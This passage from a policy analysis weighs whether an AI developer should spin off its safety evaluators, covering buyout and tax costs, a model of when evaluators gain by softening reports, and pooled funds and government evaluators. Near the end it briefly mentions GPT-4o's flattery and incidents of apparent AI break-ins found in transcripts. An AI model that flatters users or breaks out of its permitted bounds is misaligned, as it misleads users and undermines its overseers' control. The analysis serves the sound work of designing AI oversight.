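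The developer could buy out everyone's shares before the split. At $3 million per person, this would cost $900 million, but it would remove the incentive those shares create more completely than disclosure could. The contract would also have to cover shares held by relatives. In a hypothetical example from Bak-Coleman, a founder gives his shares to his sister before setting up an evaluation organisation.

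### Whether the company could pay its way

At an invented cost of $1 million per person a year, including computing, the new company would need $300 million a year. Donations at METR's recent fundraising rate would cover less than half of that. A smaller company with only the 100 evaluators would need $100 million a year, at most half of what Anthropic expects to spend annually on its partnership with Accenture. The company could therefore survive as a contractor, but surviving without its former parent would be much harder.

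New laws may create other customers, as the Illinois audit requirement should. California enacted SB 813 in September 2026, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, the law only lets evaluators earn an official designation and does not require developers to use designated evaluators. The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months.

Rival developers might also hire the spun-off company, as local telephone companies bought more equipment from Lucent after AT&T announced it would spin Lucent off. They would first want assurance that the company's staff no longer owned shares in the former parent and would not pass rivals' secrets to it. A company that received only the testers, without customers or the systems to run a business, would be a package of selected assets. In the FTC's study, such packages failed more often than ongoing businesses.

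Tax is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Section 355 of the Internal Revenue Code makes a spin-off tax-free only if it meets several conditions. The parent generally must distribute at least 80% of the new company's shares. Each company must carry on an active business with a five-year history, and the transaction must not be mainly a device for passing profits to shareholders at a lower tax rate.

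Under the Treasury's regulations, an active business must normally collect income, which a safety unit does not do. But the regulations include a similar case, in which a manufacturer spins off a research department it has run for eight years. The department qualifies as an active business even if it keeps working only for its former parent. However, the regulations treat it as evidence of a tax device if the new company mainly serves the old one and could be sold without harming the old one's business. A unit that the developer set up three years ago might also fail the requirement that the business be at least five years old.

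If the spin-off did not qualify for tax-free treatment and the unit was worth $2 billion, the developer could owe up to $420 million in federal tax, at the 21% corporate rate. Past losses might reduce that bill, but shareholders might also owe tax. The tax could deter a developer from splitting voluntarily. If Congress required a split, it could also exempt it from the tax.

### When it pays to soften a report

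The prospect of future work or access may lead evaluators to soften critical conclusions, as Brundage and colleagues point out. A simple model shows when this pays. An evaluator gains by softening a report when

q × V > p × L

Here q is the added chance of losing the client if the report is honest, V is the value of future work for that client, p is the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and L is what the evaluator would then lose.

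The table applies the model to three evaluators over five years. All the numbers are invented. For the internal team, "losing the client" means management closes the team or replaces its members, and V is the team's future pay and budget.

| | Internal team | Spin-off with one main client | Evaluator assigned and paid from a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 10% | 25% | 1% |
| V | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
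| q × V | $20 million | $50 million | $2 million |
| p | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| L | $100 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| p × L | $5 million | $25 million | $50 million |
| Result of softening | Gains $15 million | Gains $25 million | Loses $48 million |

In this example the spin-off has more reason to soften its report than the internal team did, even though it has a bigger reputation to lose and outsiders are more likely to catch it. Its q is higher because a developer can let a contract expire quietly, whereas closing its own safety team attracts attention and leaves work undone. With other numbers, such as a q below 12.5%, the spin-off would do better to report honestly.

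A contract that the developer could not end over the findings would lower q, and more clients would lower V. If the same $200 million came equally from five developers, V would be $40 million and q × V would fall to $10 million, well below the $25 million the company risked by softening its findings. Adding clients helps only if the other four developers do not mind a strict evaluator. If they all prefer a lenient one, an honest report on one developer puts the whole $200 million at risk.

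The pool discourages softening because the developer cannot choose another evaluator, which keeps q close to zero, and because an administrator repeats some of the tests, which raises p. If the administrator stopped the repeat tests and p fell to 2%, the expected loss from softening would drop to $5 million, still more than the $2 million gain. But an evaluator can also save money by skipping work, and if it saved $10 million that way, cheating would again be profitable. The Gujarat trial combined assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements for much the same reason.

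The model also applies to individuals, but the pool helps them less. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, the developer offers an evaluator a job at four times his salary. Suppose he earns $300,000, so the offer is worth an extra $3.6 million over four years, and an honest report would lower his chance of getting the job by 20 percentage points. Softening the report is then worth $720,000 to him. If he has a 20% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost him $2 million, his expected loss is only $400,000. A cooling-off period would address this better than any change to the organisation's funding.

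Some people would write an honest report whatever the consequences for them, and many choose safety work because they care about the result. The inequality measures the pressure on them but does not predict what they will do.

### An independent unit inside the developer

Caputo proposes giving safety staff protected jobs and funding and having them report directly to the board, which would lower q without moving anyone out of the company. If this cut the internal team's q from 10% to 2%, q × V would fall to $4 million, slightly less than the $5 million the team would risk by softening. The gap would be small because outsiders still would not see the reports.

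Protection on this scale is affordable. If the people who evaluate models and advise on release cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, a fund earning 4% would need $1.25 billion to pay them indefinitely. The fund would have to be outside management's control, because a parent can keep power over a unit's budget even after giving it its own board, as BT did with Openreach. Caputo also criticised the one-year terms of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which leave members little time to build up experience.

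OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee covers the board-level part of this design. OpenAI made it an independent board committee in September 2024, with the power to delay a release. When the company restructured in 2025, it committed to Delaware's attorney general that the committee could require safeguards and halt a release. The committee therefore has more formal authority than most outside evaluators.

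Caputo argues that such committees have proved ineffective when they operate only at board level, where they depend on information from staff under the chief executive. He describes Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as another attempt to balance the chief executive's power. Its members have no financial interest in the company and gain more control of it over time. Caputo reports that Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita doubts whether structures like these can restrain the profit motive.

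An internal unit has the access that a spin-off would have to negotiate, and it can keep working on models during training. But its independence depends on the company's own rules, and Caputo himself thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

### A common fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most detailed plan for paying evaluators of AI. A law would require developers to pay into a fund in advance. One body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan for the work, and a committee would check their competence and security before comparing prices. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose the replacement.

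The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. It would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could block its use. This reserve matters a great deal in the softening model because it raises p.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body to accredit auditors and assign them to developers. The fee would be optional, which is a serious weakness because a developer that disliked its auditor could threaten to leave and stop paying, unless membership brought something it wanted. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of selling AI to the government as one possible inducement.

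Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers set up the fund themselves and contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million for a top company. That would pay for many ordinary evaluations, but Anthropic alone plans to spend at least $200 million a year on its work with Accenture. A fund that pays for embedded evaluators at several developers would need a higher contribution rate.

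They also want evaluators to rotate so that no one works with the same developer for too long. Rotation reduces dependence but wastes knowledge, since an embedded evaluator may spend months learning how a developer's systems work. Random assignment also has little effect if only two organisations can carry out a particular test. A spun-off unit could add to the number of qualified evaluators, although the administrator would have to avoid assigning it to its former parent until its staff had sold their shares in that company.

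A fund determines who pays evaluators and who chooses them, but a developer could still withhold its models. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes over access to an arbitrator. Brundage and colleagues also considered pooled funds, but did not recommend any payment model because the evidence was so limited. They thought insurers deserved particular attention as possible payers. An insurer that covers the damage loses money if an evaluator understates the risk.

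### A government evaluator

Brundage and colleagues reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It can use government expertise in areas like cybersecurity and doesn't need to sell anything. But developers can still refuse it access to a model, as Anthropic has done.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has substantially fewer resources and also relies on voluntary agreements. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends reserving money for CAISI within existing budgets, giving it access to classified computers and planning how it would obtain a model in an emergency. IAPS also wants to exempt CAISI from having to release sensitive commercial information under the Freedom of Information Act.

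The exemption might persuade developers to share more, but it would make the evaluator harder to check. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism that they reveal very little about how they test frontier models. When the government tests models in secret, the public has to trust the government instead of the developer. Officials may have their own reasons for approving a model, such as wanting a national company to stay ahead of foreign rivals.

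Political control has also become a bigger concern in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, was about the president's power to remove a member of the FTC, one of the agencies Caputo used as a model. The Federation proposes leaving the testing to private auditors, with a government clearinghouse to accredit and assign them. A president with influence over the clearinghouse could still affect which auditors it accredited.

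### New products and fewer critics

A spun-off unit with a large payroll and one client would have good reason to sell something else. It might start with monitoring software or safeguards, since its staff already know how to build them. If it did, it would be testing models that relied on its own products. Something similar happened at Arthur Andersen, where the auditors built a second consulting business after the first one left the firm.

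The company might also train models of its own. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because of concerns about safety, and their company is now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Although they resigned and raised their own money rather than being spun off, their example shows that people with the expertise to make frontier models safer can also build them, and that investors will fund them to do so. A spin-off with impatient shareholders could face more pressure to develop models quickly than a safety unit funded by its parent.

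Congress or the company's founding documents could prohibit this. Section 273(d), which restricted manufacturing by companies that certified telephone equipment, offers a partial model. A ban would preserve the company's neutrality, but each business it closed off would leave the company more dependent on fees from developers.

The developer would lose people who might have objected to its decisions. Caputo wrote in 2024 that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the company replaced its board. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, has founded AVERI, an institute that campaigns for outside audits. He can now criticise developers publicly but no longer works beside the people who decide on a release, and a spin-off would put hundreds of people in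 the same position at once.

Some of an in-house safety unit's influence comes from informal judgments, like the testers' hunch about GPT-4o's flattery, and would be difficult to write into a contract. A spun-off unit would deliver the tests the developer ordered, and may not hear about a worrying result until someone at the developer decides to share it.

Companies don't always listen to internal critics, and an outsider's questions can prompt staff to recheck their work. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some others. Anthropic says it found these while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and that they contained a fourth incident. METR's involvement helped uncover the incident, but Anthropic's own staff knew where the records were and could recognise what they had missed.

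When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it said the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". A developer that spun off its entire safety unit would have few people left who could tell whether an outside warning was right, or fix the model if it was. This is a strong argument for moving only some of the evaluators and leaving a capable safety team behind.
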